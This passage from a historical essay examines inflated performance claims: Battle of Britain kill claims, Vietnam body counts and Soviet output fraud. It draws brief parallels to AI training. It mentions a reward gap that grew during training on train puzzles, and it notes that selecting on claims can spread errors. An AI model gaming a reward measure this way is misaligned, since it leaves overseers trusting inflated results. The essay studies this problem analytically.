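Double counting is more likely when many fighters attack together, so comparing tactics by their claims can favour the tactic with the worst errors. The RAF was still trying out the "Big Wing", a formation of five squadrons under Squadron Leader Douglas Bader. On 15 September the wing claimed 52 aircraft, 28% of the day's claims. Price could confirm only five of these, plus two shared with other units. He also found four occasions when the wing's pilots fired at aircraft that were already going down.

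On Price's figures, the wing made about seven claims for every victory it won or shared. The other defenders made 133 claims and can have destroyed at most 51 aircraft, or at least 2.6 claims per aircraft. Price concludes that the wing destroyed somewhat fewer aircraft than its five squadrons would have if they had fought singly or in pairs, and that its claims led people to overrate the tactic for many years. He still thinks the wing was worth the effort, because German crews who had heard that the RAF was almost finished met more than fifty fighters in formation over London, and their confidence collapsed. The count of aircraft destroyed does not measure this effect.

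A commander who chose tactics by the number of claims would have favoured those that produced more double counting, even if every pilot was honest. Selection can therefore spread errors without anyone trying to exploit them. This makes the Big Wing a closer parallel to AI training than deliberate fraud would be.

### How German claims affected the battle

German claims were further from the truth. Cox's *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence* reports that the Luftwaffe claimed 444 British aircraft over seven days between 24 August and 15 September on which the RAF lost 144. For 12–19 August, German intelligence claimed 644 when the true figure was 141. It also believed by 17 August that the Luftwaffe had permanently destroyed eleven airfields, although every RAF airfield was working that day.

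Cox took the daily claims from situation reports written at the time. The Luftwaffe confirmed pilots' personal scores separately and more slowly, normally requiring a witness, so these figures do not measure how well that process worked. A witness can confirm that an aircraft fell but may not know whether another pilot also claimed it.

German intelligence was a corrupted checker, organised in a way that made correction unlikely. The Luftwaffe's intelligence department answered to its operations department, and operations officers often wrote the assessments themselves. The head of intelligence, "Beppo" Schmid, had a reputation for making his reports more palatable to Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander.

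German commanders then acted on the claims. At a conference in early September, Albert Kesselring said that his forces had destroyed RAF Fighter Command, while Hugo Sperrle said it still had 1,000 aircraft. Kesselring's view prevailed, and the Luftwaffe switched its main attack from airfields to London. Cox considers the switch a serious mistake, because Fighter Command had come closest to defeat while the Germans were bombing its most important airfields. He thinks the false claims only partly explain the decision, since many German commanders already believed that an attack on London would win the battle.

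The British also misled the Germans into thinking that successful attacks had failed. German bombers put several radar stations out of action in August, but the British kept transmitting from damaged stations that could no longer receive. German signals intelligence concluded that the bombing had failed, and the Luftwaffe soon gave up the attacks, which Cox judges would have crippled the defence if they had continued. An enemy can interfere with checks on its losses in this way because it controls some of the evidence.

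### Wrecks, radio messages and the enemy's stock

British air intelligence was independent of the operational commanders, yet it accepted its own side's claims almost as readily as they did. In October 1940 its staff noticed that fighter pilots and anti-aircraft gunners had claimed 2,091 aircraft between 8 August and 2 October, but that they could identify only 837 losses from wrecks and intercepted radio messages. Actual losses were about 1,300. Requiring a wreck or a message would therefore have missed about 460 real losses, while accepting every claim added nearly 800 false ones.

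Cox writes that the staff looked for reasons why the evidence of losses was incomplete and never asked whether the defenders had overclaimed. They could have treated the two numbers as lower and upper limits. In August a member of Parliament had already proposed inviting American and other neutral journalists to help compile the figures, but the Ministry of Information replied that this was a matter for the armed services (Hansard, 1940).

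Another check is to compare claims with the number of aircraft the enemy has, but this requires a good estimate of that number. In June 1940 British intelligence estimated that the Luftwaffe had 5,000 front-line aircraft and 7,000 in reserve, when it had about 2,000 and 1,000. Against an enemy with 12,000 aircraft, even 2,692 claims would have looked plausible. The British lowered their estimate in July but still set it too high. The Germans underestimated British fighter production, expecting 180 to 300 a month when the factories averaged 450 to 500 between July and September. By German calculations Fighter Command should have ceased to exist, and its continued resistance puzzled them.

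In 1941 the RAF had a much better estimate of the force it was fighting. It was now on the offensive, sending fighters across northern France, where German aircraft crashed on German-held ground. *Toward the Offensive*, a chapter of an official RAF history, reports that from mid-June to the end of July the RAF claimed to have destroyed 322 German aircraft and lost 123 of its own. The German day-fighter force in the area had only about 200 aircraft and actually lost 81.

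The size of the German force provides a simple test of the British claim. It fell from 200 aircraft in June to 140 in August, so losses exceeded replacements by about 60. For the claim to be right, about 262 new aircraft would have had to arrive, compared with about 21 for the true loss. British intelligence knew that the Germans had brought back pilots from the Russian front but had moved only one unit, in an exchange. To reject the claim, it would still have needed to rule out a large delivery from the factories.

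The error made the RAF seem to be winning in 1941. It claimed some 800 German fighters that year and lost 462 fighter pilots, a ratio of nearly two to one in its favour. The Germans had actually lost 183 aircraft, so the RAF was losing by about five to two. Cox traces the error to the previous autumn, when the RAF had the wrecks it needed to develop a realistic way of assessing claims but did not use them.

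### Photographs of night bombing

Bomber crews made similar mistakes, but their commanders accepted the correction. In September 1941 the RAF assessed photographs taken during a hundred recent raids. Only a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, only a tenth had.

German records for Cologne also show far fewer bombs than crews claimed. Between June 1941 and February 1942, crews who said they had bombed the city reported dropping about 6,600 high-explosive bombs and 147,000 small incendiaries. The Germans registered 1,100 high-explosive bombs and 12,000 incendiaries. Some incendiaries may have burned out unnoticed, but the missing high-explosive bombs probably fell elsewhere or failed to explode.

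The crews had navigated in the dark, often above cloud, and usually could not tell when they were in the wrong place. Photographs were a better check than further questioning because they did not depend on what the crews believed. The Air Staff accepted the evidence and prepared to equip much of the force with a new navigation aid, but it did not correct the more optimistic account given to the public.

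### Tank claims in Normandy

After the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, ground troops often captured places that aircraft had recently attacked, so a British army research section could inspect the wrecks. Its account, *Operational Research in N.W. Europe*, includes notes on examining battlefields and questioning soldiers and civilians.

The best-known case is Mortain, where German tanks counter-attacked on 7 August. *Best Tank Killer of WW2 continued*, an online discussion that reproduces a passage from a book, reports claims of 89 tanks destroyed and 56 damaged by the RAF's rocket-firing Typhoon aircraft. For the longer period from 7 to 10 August, *Combat Aircraft Versus Armour in WWII* reports claims of 140 tanks destroyed by the British tactical air force and 112 by the American one. Researchers who examined the battlefield found that the claims did not match the wrecks.

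The weapon's inaccuracy was another reason to doubt the claims. A British report on attacks in April and May 1944 implied that a salvo of eight rockets had about a 0.7% chance of hitting a given tank in combat. At that rate, 89 hits would take about 12,700 salvos. For comparison, Fighter Command flew 705 sorties in all on 15 September 1940. The estimate is rough, because a tightly packed column would have been easier to hit.

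The section's first such investigation, at La Baleine, found that bombs had knocked out none of the tanks or self-propelled guns and rockets had destroyed only a few, according to an account on Weapons and Warfare. But there was good evidence that the air attack had led German crews to abandon or destroy their own vehicles to avoid further attacks. Investigators also found abandoned tanks at Mortain, and both American and German accounts of that battle describe the aircraft as decisive.

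The pilots had therefore overstated how many tanks they destroyed, but they were largely right that their attacks had worked. If the aim was to stop a German column, counting only the tanks with rocket damage would have undervalued the attacks.

### Telling honest errors from learned ones

Comparisons of totals can show that claims were wrong without showing why, but the pattern over time gives some evidence of the cause. In the Battle of Britain, the RAF overclaimed heavily when large forces met and hardly at all when they did not. The same thing happened over France, where the Germans lost 58 aircraft in the relatively quiet months before mid-June 1941, 14 more than the RAF had claimed. Pilots who had learned to invent victories could have done so in quiet periods too, so the pattern suggests honest confusion, although deliberate false claims are also easiest to hide in a confused battle.

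A learned trick should become more common with practice. In the three heavy phases of the Battle of Britain, the RAF made 1.87, 1.70 and then 1.94 claims for each German loss, with little trend over nearly eight weeks. By contrast, the reward gap in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles grew during training. The RAF's ratio rose to about four claims per loss over France in the summer of 1941, but this is not good evidence that pilots had learned to exaggerate, because they were now fighting over enemy territory, where nobody on their side could count the wrecks.

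Totals for a whole air force can also hide a few dishonest pilots. Finding them requires records of individual claims, preferably from a period when the rewards changed. Researchers have used such records to study how public honours affected German fighter pilots.

A headquarters that only needs a more accurate total can apply a well-chosen discount to its units' claims, whether the errors are honest or not. Panzerworld's *German Tank Kill Claims* describes how the German army's intelligence department for the eastern front did this with its own units' claims of Soviet tanks, changing the size of the reduction over time. A discount does not identify the false claims, however, so it is little use for deciding who deserves a medal. If units know the discount and are rewarded on the reduced figure, they can cancel it out by claiming more.

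## Surveys and testimony: the Vietnam body count

Historians of the Vietnam War have no equivalent of the Luftwaffe's loss records. North Vietnam and the Viet Cong published few detailed statistics during or after the war. Judgements of the American body count therefore rest mostly on what officers later said about it, and partly on documents American forces captured.

### Why headquarters counted bodies

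Vietnam had no front line, so the Americans could not follow their progress on a map as the Allies had in France in 1944. Washington also never allowed its army to launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. The American headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), hoped to win by attrition, removing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Planners called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point".

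*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) traces how the body count became policy. At a Honolulu conference in February 1966, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and the Secretary of State gave General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, several goals, including attrition at a rate that matched the enemy's ability to field new men. McNamara later explained that the command undertook the body count because it could not recognise this crossover point without some idea of the enemy's losses.

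### How a count reached Saigon

MACV's rule for a confirmed kill required the body of a male of fighting age, or of someone else known to have carried arms. Units were not to report probable kills, and counts from the air had to meet the same standard. An honest soldier could follow this rule and still report a dead farmer as an enemy, because a man of fighting age counted whether or not he had a weapon.

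The platoon or company that had fought counted the bodies and radioed the number to its battalion, which passed it up through brigade and division to Saigon. An artillery strike might leave only scattered limbs to count. Soldiers rarely marked the bodies they had counted, so a second unit could count them again.

Pressure to report body counts came down the same chain. In late 1965, at the end of a nine-day siege of a Special Forces camp, MACV's chief of staff wanted a count for a briefing. The camp's commander, Major Charles Beckwith, refused to give one because his men had not yet left the camp. By the time he reported 40 dead, Saigon had announced five times as many. Norman Schwarzkopf's callers told him to make a number up, and according to *The War in Numbers*, he would eventually answer "OK, the body count was 250" to make them stop asking.

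Headquarters then added an allowance for wounded men who would die later or never fight again. The allowance began at 28 for every 100 known dead and had reached 35 by 1967. It enlarged false claims along with true ones, so at the later rate Schwarzkopf's 250 would have become about 338 enemy losses.

The allowance was probably too high. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints studies in which the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office checked MACV's figures against captured enemy papers. Hospital reports among these papers implied that about 7% of the wounded died or became permanently disabled. That rate would justify an allowance of 12 to 21 per 100 dead, depending on the year.

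### Counts and careers

Officers who did not report high counts risked their promotion. On a visit in October 1966, McNamara showed displeasure that one division's count was lower than another's. Douglas Kinnard, an American general who later studied the war as an academic, liked to tell of a colonel who blamed a low count on the Viet Cong getting harder to find. The colonel's general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," in the version printed in *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013).

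Short tours added to the pressure. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) points out that officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months, while winning over a district took much longer. The body count was the one result they could reliably change before they left.

The body count could affect officers even when their superiors did not press them for high figures. Colonel Donald Siebert, who commanded a brigade in the 9th Infantry Division, recalled that his superior did not overemphasise body counts. Low figures still made him wonder whether his tactics were too cautious. He reviewed his operations and decided that the enemy was avoiding battle.

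The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest among its platoons, with the following scores:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each "possible body count" | +10 |
| Each enemy crew-served weapon captured | +100 |
| Each tactical radio captured | +200 |
| Each American soldier killed | −500 |

Weapons and radios are harder to invent than bodies, so it made sense to score them highly. But the contest also gave points for "possible" bodies, which MACV's own rule excluded. A platoon lost 500 points for a dead American but none for a false claim. Systems Analysis staff saw the same imbalance throughout the army. An officer who reported low enemy losses could face "sharp questions" about why so many Americans had died, but overstating them had no consequences for him, so the penalty for cheating in the earlier audit arithmetic was close to zero.

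But commanders differed. The journalist Thomas Ricks quotes General Frederick Weyand, who led the same 25th Division for part of the war, as saying that he did not know its body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". The Systems Analysis office also wrote in 1967 that American forces tried hard to keep the counts honest.

### Kinnard's survey of the generals

Kinnard left the army in 1970, earned a doctorate and became a professor of political science. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. Jones (2026), in an essay on the resulting book, *The War Managers*, reports that 64% replied, as does Old Hickory's Weblog's *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007). A bookseller's description, World of Books' *The War Managers*, gives 67% but misdates the survey to 1947. The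 64% figure, or about 111 replies, is better supported.

Of those who replied, 61% said body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio (enemy dead per American death) a misleading way to estimate progress. In added comments, one general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army", and another described the count as "a fake – totally worthless".

The 61% comes to about 68 generals, or 39% of all those Kinnard wrote to. The true share would be 39% if every general who did not reply had disagreed, and 75% if they had all agreed. Even 39% is striking for a group that had run the war and had some reason to defend its record.

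The survey is good evidence that senior commanders distrusted the count, but it doesn't measure the error. "Often inflated" could mean 10% too high or five times too high. Kinnard himself later told The Washington Post that 61% had said the count was "grossly exaggerated", a stronger phrase than the answer they had chosen. Most of the generals had also served well above the level of the platoons that did the counting, so they must have relied partly on what others told them.

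Officers looking back on a failed war have a motive to blame a discredited statistic, or the civilians who demanded it. The generals surveyed in 1974 had only partial hindsight, because South Vietnam had not yet fallen, and 57% of them gave its army a better than even chance of holding out. Schwarzkopf spoke in 1991, when the body count was already notorious and the Gulf War had made him famous, so he risked little by speaking candidly.

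Anonymity protected the generals. After the book came out, Westmoreland telephoned Kinnard several times to find out who had made a particular comment, and Kinnard refused to tell him. But anonymity also prevents historians from comparing a general's opinion with the reports his own units filed.

### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a densely populated farming region. Askonas reports 10,899 enemy dead, 2,579 prisoners and 748 captured weapons, or one weapon for every 14.6 dead.

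Soldiers normally carry weapons, so the ratio suggests that units killed many unarmed civilians, reported many bodies that did not exist, or both. The ratio alone is not enough to determine which.

The gap between the body count and the number of weapons captured could also have more innocent causes. Survivors may have carried off the weapons of the dead, or helicopters and artillery may have killed fighters in places that no infantry searched afterwards. Weapons can sink in canals and flooded fields. Some of the Viet Cong's porters and other support staff may also have been unarmed.

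A captured notebook in Thayer's collection shows that a real battle can produce a high ratio of deaths to weapons lost. It describes a fight in late December 1965 in which several Viet Cong units recorded at least 40 dead but only two rifles and a carbine lost. Air strikes and artillery had damaged other weapons. This is at least 13 deaths for each weapon lost, nearly the same as in Speedy Express, and it comes from the enemy's own records. But this was a single fight, and for the same explanation to account for Speedy Express, the enemy would have had to save its weapons almost as successfully over six months of defeats.

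The ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure how many civilians died. An investigator would ask who had died in each action, whether infantry had reached the bodies, and what villagers and local hospitals reported. Other evidence, including the mass killings in the Delta that Type Investigations reported, makes the more serious explanation likely. American officials in charge of winning over the population were furious at the time because the operation had undone years of work. Ewell still received a promotion and a larger command.

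Requiring a weapon for every body would not have solved the problem. The journalist Deborah Nelson describes how Sergeant Roy Bumgarner killed two teenage duck-herders and an irrigation worker in 1969. He had one of his men set off a grenade by their heads, left weapons beside the remains and reported three enemy dead. Nelson was told that Bumgarner was taking part in a body-count competition at the time. Colombian soldiers later manufactured outcomes of this kind in much larger numbers. Bumgarner's killings came to light because angry villagers demanded an investigation. A court martial convicted him, reduced his rank and fined him $582.

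### Whether the total was roughly right

The historian Edwin Moïse accepts in *The War in Numbers* that officers wildly exaggerated their counts, but he doubts that the reported total of enemy deaths was far too high. He argues that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths happened where American or South Vietnamese troops could count them. Many soldiers died under bombing or shellfire in places that nobody inspected, many probably died of disease, and comrades carried away the bodies of others. Moïse thinks these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones.

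Vietnam's government has since said that communist forces had 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. The Americans claimed to have killed 851,000 between 1965 and 1972. Moïse finds no obvious conflict between the figures, but the comparison is a weak test of the American count, since the Vietnamese figure covers a longer period and looks like a rough estimate.

Askonas, drawing on Daddis's research, thinks the American estimates were wrong by no more than 15 or 20%. He argues that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful than those of small patrols. This fits poorly with Moïse's argument, which depends on most such deaths going uncounted. Askonas doesn't show how he arrived at his figure, and it can't be more accurate than the Vietnamese numbers it is based on.

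The Pentagon's analysts reached a less favourable result. They used captured documents to work out what share of an enemy unit died each month, then multiplied that rate by MACV's estimate of the enemy's strength. They published one set of estimates in January 1968 and another in October, after collecting more documents. The figures for the three years from 1965 to 1967 compare as follows.

| | Official figure | January 1968 estimate | October 1968 estimate |
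|---|---|---|---|
| Killed in action | 179,100 | 127,400 | about 85,000 |
| All losses, including wounded, prisoners and deserters | 289,400 | 386,200 | about 140,000 |

Battle deaths were 29% below the body count in the first estimate and more than 50% below it in the second. The first estimate of total losses was still higher than MACV's because it included 96,500 men lost to disease and a large number of deserters. In October the analysts dropped the losses to disease, for which they had too little evidence, and greatly reduced their estimate of deserters. They had based the earlier desertion rate for guerrillas on only seven documents.

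The January estimate of deaths was also biased upwards, because the analysts had left out documents from units that reported no deaths. Both estimates were biased downwards because MACV underestimated the enemy's strength. If its figures missed a third of the enemy, the estimated deaths would be a third too low. The captured documents are therefore evidence that units overclaimed, but they don't show by how much.

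MACV defended its count with a study of 70 similar documents, which put enemy deaths in 1966 about 4.5% above the official figure. The Pentagon analysts found that MACV had treated the documents as covering one month each, when they covered about a month and a half on average. Correcting this and using revised strength figures reduced the estimate to about a fifth below the body count.

Whether MACV had reached its goal depends on which estimate is used. By official figures, the enemy lost about 142,600 people in 1967 and gained about 122,000, so it had passed the crossover point. By the October 1968 estimate, it lost about 59,000, less than half of what it gained. The enemy did not appear to be running out of men when it launched the nationwide Tet Offensive in January 1968, partly because MACV had underestimated its size.

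### How a fair total can hide bad conduct

Suppose 1,000 enemy soldiers die in a province and troops find 450 of the bodies. The units report these 450, add 400 invented kills, and count 100 dead civilians as soldiers. Their total of 950 is only 5% too low, although more than half of the claimed kills are false. The total is accurate enough for a planner in Saigon who needs a rough figure, but a general who uses the same reports to decide which colonel to promote may choose the one who invented the most kills or whose men killed the most civilians.

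The number of uncounted deaths depended on the bombing and the terrain, while the number of invented ones depended on what officers thought their superiors wanted, so the two errors would not reliably cancel out. Askonas argues that the count would have stayed useful if MACV had been able to collect it in complete secrecy. The damage came from judging officers by figures they supplied themselves.

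The incentive also changed what units did, even when they reported accurately. Commanders could raise the count by chasing the enemy and leaving the villages to others. At Honolulu the government had also asked for 235,000 more people living in secure areas by the end of 1966. That June, MACV reported that search-and-destroy operations predominated and that the secure share of the population had risen by 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 16,000 people. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort, but Westmoreland had his own reason for it. He believed he had to defeat the enemy's large units before the villages could be safe.

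In the case of South Vietnam's coastal patrols, the effect of a measure is easier to separate from that of strategy. In 1964 American advisers began to judge these naval patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched for weapons. A Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols recalled that pressure to raise the number sent them to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly. The searches were real but less useful, because by his account the patrols were more likely to find the enemy elsewhere.

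The strategy of attrition might have failed even if the body counts had been accurate. One army report found that the enemy had started 88% of the fighting, so the enemy could limit its losses by avoiding battle. General William DePuy, a leading supporter of attrition, conceded decades later that the Americans had not understood how many losses North Vietnam was willing to accept.

### Why other measures did not correct the count

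MACV collected more than 180 different measures, according to Askonas. In principle it could have compared its claims with the enemy's strength, as the RAF could have done over France in 1941.

But headquarters was also under pressure to report that the enemy was small. Its figure for the Viet Cong's political organisation was 39,175 in January 1966 and did not change until October 1967. In May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double that figure and to raise the number of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

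The CIA then pressed for higher numbers. The official total was 297,000, while even the lowest estimates MACV's own analysts could justify were well over 400,000. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* puts the CIA's range at 500,000 to 600,000. McChristian's successor told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total above the one already given to the press. One of the analysts later published an account of the episode, "Being Ordered to Lie".

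The dispute was partly about whom to count. Many of the militia were part-time villagers, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to count them with regular soldiers. In October 1967 MACV removed the militia and the political organisation from the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852. But disagreement over whom to count cannot explain the errors in MACV's figures for regular North Vietnamese troops. MACV listed 55,744 of them in South Vietnam at the end of January 1968, as the Tet Offensive began, and by July it had raised its estimate for the same date to 93,501.

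In 1940 the British overestimated the Luftwaffe's size, which made their inflated claims look plausible. MACV's low estimates of enemy strength should have cast doubt on its high body counts, but nobody at headquarters had much reason to point this out, because the underestimates and the inflated counts both suggested that the war was going well.

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which the Americans introduced in 1967, rated almost every hamlet in South Vietnam from A, for secure government control, down to E, with a separate category for hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled outright. American and Vietnamese officers could influence the ratings of the areas they were responsible for, and often raised them. The system left out some hamlets under full Viet Cong control because the government did not recognise them as hamlets.

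Even so, the system could record setbacks. The number of hamlets in the three best categories fell from 5,331 in January 1968 to 4,679 in May, after the Tet Offensive, and then rose to 9,174 by January 1970. Moïse considers the ratings probably more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength. The ratings could show that a high body count had not made a district safer, but not whether the reported deaths had occurred or who had died.

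Before American combat units arrived, the State Department's intelligence bureau had tried to use military statistics critically, and its pessimistic report of October 1963 angered McNamara. Ricks prints McNamara's note to the Secretary of State, in which he offered to drop the matter if the department issued no more military appraisals without the approval of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. McNamara soon changed his mind about the war, and by December he was admitting that it was going badly. He stopped pressing for favourable statistics after that, but General Paul Harkins, then MACV's commander, kept doing so until he left in June 1964. The bureau's report is evidence that analysts whose careers did not depend on showing success could detect failure even in flawed statistics.

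## Archives and interviews: Soviet output targets

Soviet factory managers, like American officers in Vietnam, supplied many of the figures their superiors used to judge them. But factories also had customers, and a customer who needed 100 tonnes of steel and received 70 had a reason to complain. Historians also have better sources on the Soviet case. Émigrés described the system to Western researchers during the Cold War, and researchers have since gained access to secret court and party files on managers caught cheating.

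The Communist Party's leaders set priorities for the economy. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Quotas for food and timber were in units of weight or volume. Most industrial quotas were for *gross output*, the total value of a factory's products at prices the planners had fixed. It included the value of materials the factory had bought from others.

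A manager's bonus depended on reaching 100% of the quota. A director whose factory fell one percentage point short in a month lost a bonus usually worth 20–50% of his basic salary, and in some cases as much as 200%. One per cent of a month's output is only a few hours' production, so a manager who was slightly behind had a strong reason to make up the difference somehow. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) takes the bonus figures from *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) by the economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed émigrés about how factories worked.

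### Heavy, costly and unwanted goods

A factory could meet a quota for gross output by using expensive materials. Suppose it turns 60 rubles' worth of cloth into a coat that the planners price at 100 rubles. If it does the same work on cloth worth 110 rubles and the price rises to match, the coat adds 150 rubles to its gross output. The mill that wove the cloth also includes it in its own output, so national totals count the cloth twice. The CIA cited growing double counting as one reason official figures overstated Soviet growth. It thought disguised price rises were more important. Factories could charge more for a supposedly new product, and the statistics recorded the increase as growth.

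A quota in tonnes rewarded weight. The British economist Alec Nove wrote in *The Soviet Economic System* (1977) that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously thick and heavy for this reason. Sheet glass was also too heavy under such plans, and paper was too thick. A steelworks that accepted an order for thin sheet risked missing its own target. These goods were real, but they used more material than customers wanted, as the multitask model predicts when weight earns a reward and usefulness does not. Nove called such examples "semi-anecdotal", and they do not show how much Soviet output was wasted this way.

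The best-known example of a gamed Soviet target is probably a joke. In the popular version, told in the online discussion *Did a Soviet nail factory produce useless nails to improve metrics?*, a factory with a quota for the number of nails made hundreds of thousands of tiny, useless ones. When Moscow switched to a quota by weight, the factory made nails weighing a pound each. The giant nail comes from a cartoon that the Soviet satirical magazine Krokodil published around 1960. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and his boss replies that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan. The cartoon is good evidence that Soviet readers recognised the problem, but not that any factory made such nails.

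Factories could get rid of poor or unsuitable goods because most buyers had no other supplier. In a shortage, buyers were often safer accepting the wrong goods and hoarding them than waiting for the right ones.

### The ratchet effect

Planners partly based each new target on the factory's latest output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this an almost universal feature of economic planning. This was reasonable because a factory's results contain information about its capacity that the manager may not volunteer. But a manager who expects this year's success to become next year's target has a reason to limit output. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

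Suppose a factory can make 120 units in a normal year and 110 in a bad one. The target is 100, and the manager earns 50 points for reaching it and 1 more for each extra unit. Next year's target will equal this year's output.

| | Output in year 1 (normal) | Points in year 1 | Output in year 2 (bad) | Points in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager produces all he can | 120 | 70 | 110 | 0 | 70 |
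| Manager holds back | 101 | 51 | 102 | 51 | 102 |

A cautious Soviet manager earned more by leaving part of the factory idle. According to Berliner, a manager's first priority was to get a low quota. Managers also kept stocks of equipment and materials for emergencies, and hid them because planners who found them would have demanded more output.

Harrison's files contain some indirect evidence of the ratchet effect. In the 16 cases where he could compare a manager's false claim with the plan, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%, although managers could earn generous rewards for exceeding it. They may have feared that a higher claim would raise their next target, or that a claim far above the plan would attract attention. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the files.

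### Padding the reports

Russians called fictional output *pripiski*, meaning "add-ons". Harrison studied two sets of files on this kind of fraud from 1943 to 1962. The first came from a crackdown that the government ordered in a secret decree of July 1946. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and the justice ministries of the Soviet republics sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them, which covered 163 defendants. The second set came from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. It looked into 101 complaints about plan fraud and upheld 88, involving 454 people.

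These frauds were large. The average trial concerned output worth 25% of the plan for the period, and the average party case 22%. The average loss was about 124,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases, when the average monthly wage was between 570 and 1,000 rubles. A few very large cases raise the average losses, and the medians were 20,000 rubles in the trials and 329,000 in the party cases.

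Harrison sorted the party cases by method. Some involved more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 88.

| Method | What the manager did | Cases | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Used undeclared equipment, workers or land | 5 | 3% |
| Borrowed output | Reported goods that the factory would finish later | 21 | 7% |
| Simple fraud | Reported substandard or non-existent goods | 15 | 17% |
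| Joint scheme | Arranged false or repeated sales with the buyer | 23 | 18% |
| Unclassified | Files too vague to tell | 31 | 8% |

The sizes are rough, since Harrison could calculate them for only one case of hidden reserves and at most 12 of any other method.

Using hidden reserves could involve real output. For example, a cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew cotton on undeclared land to make its yield per hectare look higher than it was.

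A tank factory in Cheliabinsk borrowed output from the following month to meet its targets on paper. It reported that it had fulfilled its plan for August 1943, but did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to complete. On 2 October it reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the September plan, but it did not finish until 15 October. The scheme seems to have failed because the factory won third prize in a national production contest, and its workers began to grumble about an honour they knew they had not earned.

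Simple fraud could leave people without usable homes. In the last days of 1960, officials in the same city accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished even though they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating. Some had no roof. City officials had shared an illegal bonus of a million rubles for the previous year's construction.

In one scheme, the buyer colluded with the farms. In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine "sold" the state buying office 2,000 tonnes of potatoes, which they promised to store until spring. The office paid them 340 rubles a tonne and gave them receipts, which counted towards the plan. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms paid the office the retail price of 700 rubles a tonne for failing to deliver. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, the office recorded a profitable sale, and people in eastern Ukraine did not get the potatoes.

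In another kind of joint scheme, the same goods circulated more than once. In December 1958, officials in the Krasnyi Kholm district told a dozen farms to send agents to buy butter and other dairy products in shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these to the state as their own produce. These sales were manufactured outcomes, because the state received real butter but the country had no more of it than before.

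A scheme like this could work for one district but not for every district at once. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in Riazan province, made ambitious promises that Khrushchev endorsed, and other regions made similar ones. They slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, passed the same meat between provinces and counted it repeatedly, and reported future deliveries as already made. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

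Some of the meat reported in the Riazan affair was real, but slaughtering more animals one year left fewer for the next. Harrison argues that meeting the plan honestly would have done even more damage because Larionov would have had to kill more of the herds, so the lies partly protected the province from an impossible target.

### Conspiracies, patrons and punishment

Padding a report usually required accomplices. The average trial had about three defendants and the average party case about five offenders, with a maximum of 76. Joint schemes were the largest, averaging more than 12 people.

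Harrison argues that medium-sized groups were best at avoiding detection, because a manager with only one accomplice might lack the support to cover up a fraud, while a large group was more likely to include someone who would talk. He found fewer medium-sized groups in the files than a standard statistical curve would predict, and infers that more of them escaped detection. This evidence is weak, because nobody knows the true distribution of group sizes and a smooth curve may fit small whole numbers badly. His counts of small, medium and large groups also add up to only 48 of the 59 trials.

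The 1946–47 courts were severe, convicting 242 of the first 249 people prosecuted, sending most of them to prison and sentencing four to death. Other things being equal, each extra defendant in a case added about five months to the average sentence and more than a year to the longest one. But the campaign was small for a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. By comparison, Soviet courts jailed more than 300,000 people in 1948 for theft of state or collective property.

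At other times, managers had little to fear. The party settled about four-fifths of its proven cases with a transfer to another post or a lighter penalty, such as a reprimand. It considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the loss, the method or the number of people involved.

Local party leaders protected managers partly because their own careers depended on the same figures. In Cheliabinsk, the provincial party secretary learned that the tank factory was behind and told its director to catch up quietly. Even honest superiors had reason to be lenient because experienced managers were scarce. Almost everyone had to break some rules to keep production going, so it was hard to tell a loyal offender from a selfish one. Punishing a manager for missing an impossible target might also have forced the leadership to admit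 that the plan was wrong.

Superiors could benefit from knowing about a manager's offences, because the threat of exposure made him easier to control. Whistle-blowers often faced retaliation from the people they had reported.

*Plan, siphoning and corruption in the Soviet command economy* (Harrison and Kim, 2001) suggests that planners may also have overlooked some illegal dealing because managers who used corruptly obtained resources for production could make more real goods and fulfil the plan more honestly. This would not excuse the officials who shared the housing bonus in Cheliabinsk.

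### What files of detected fraud leave out

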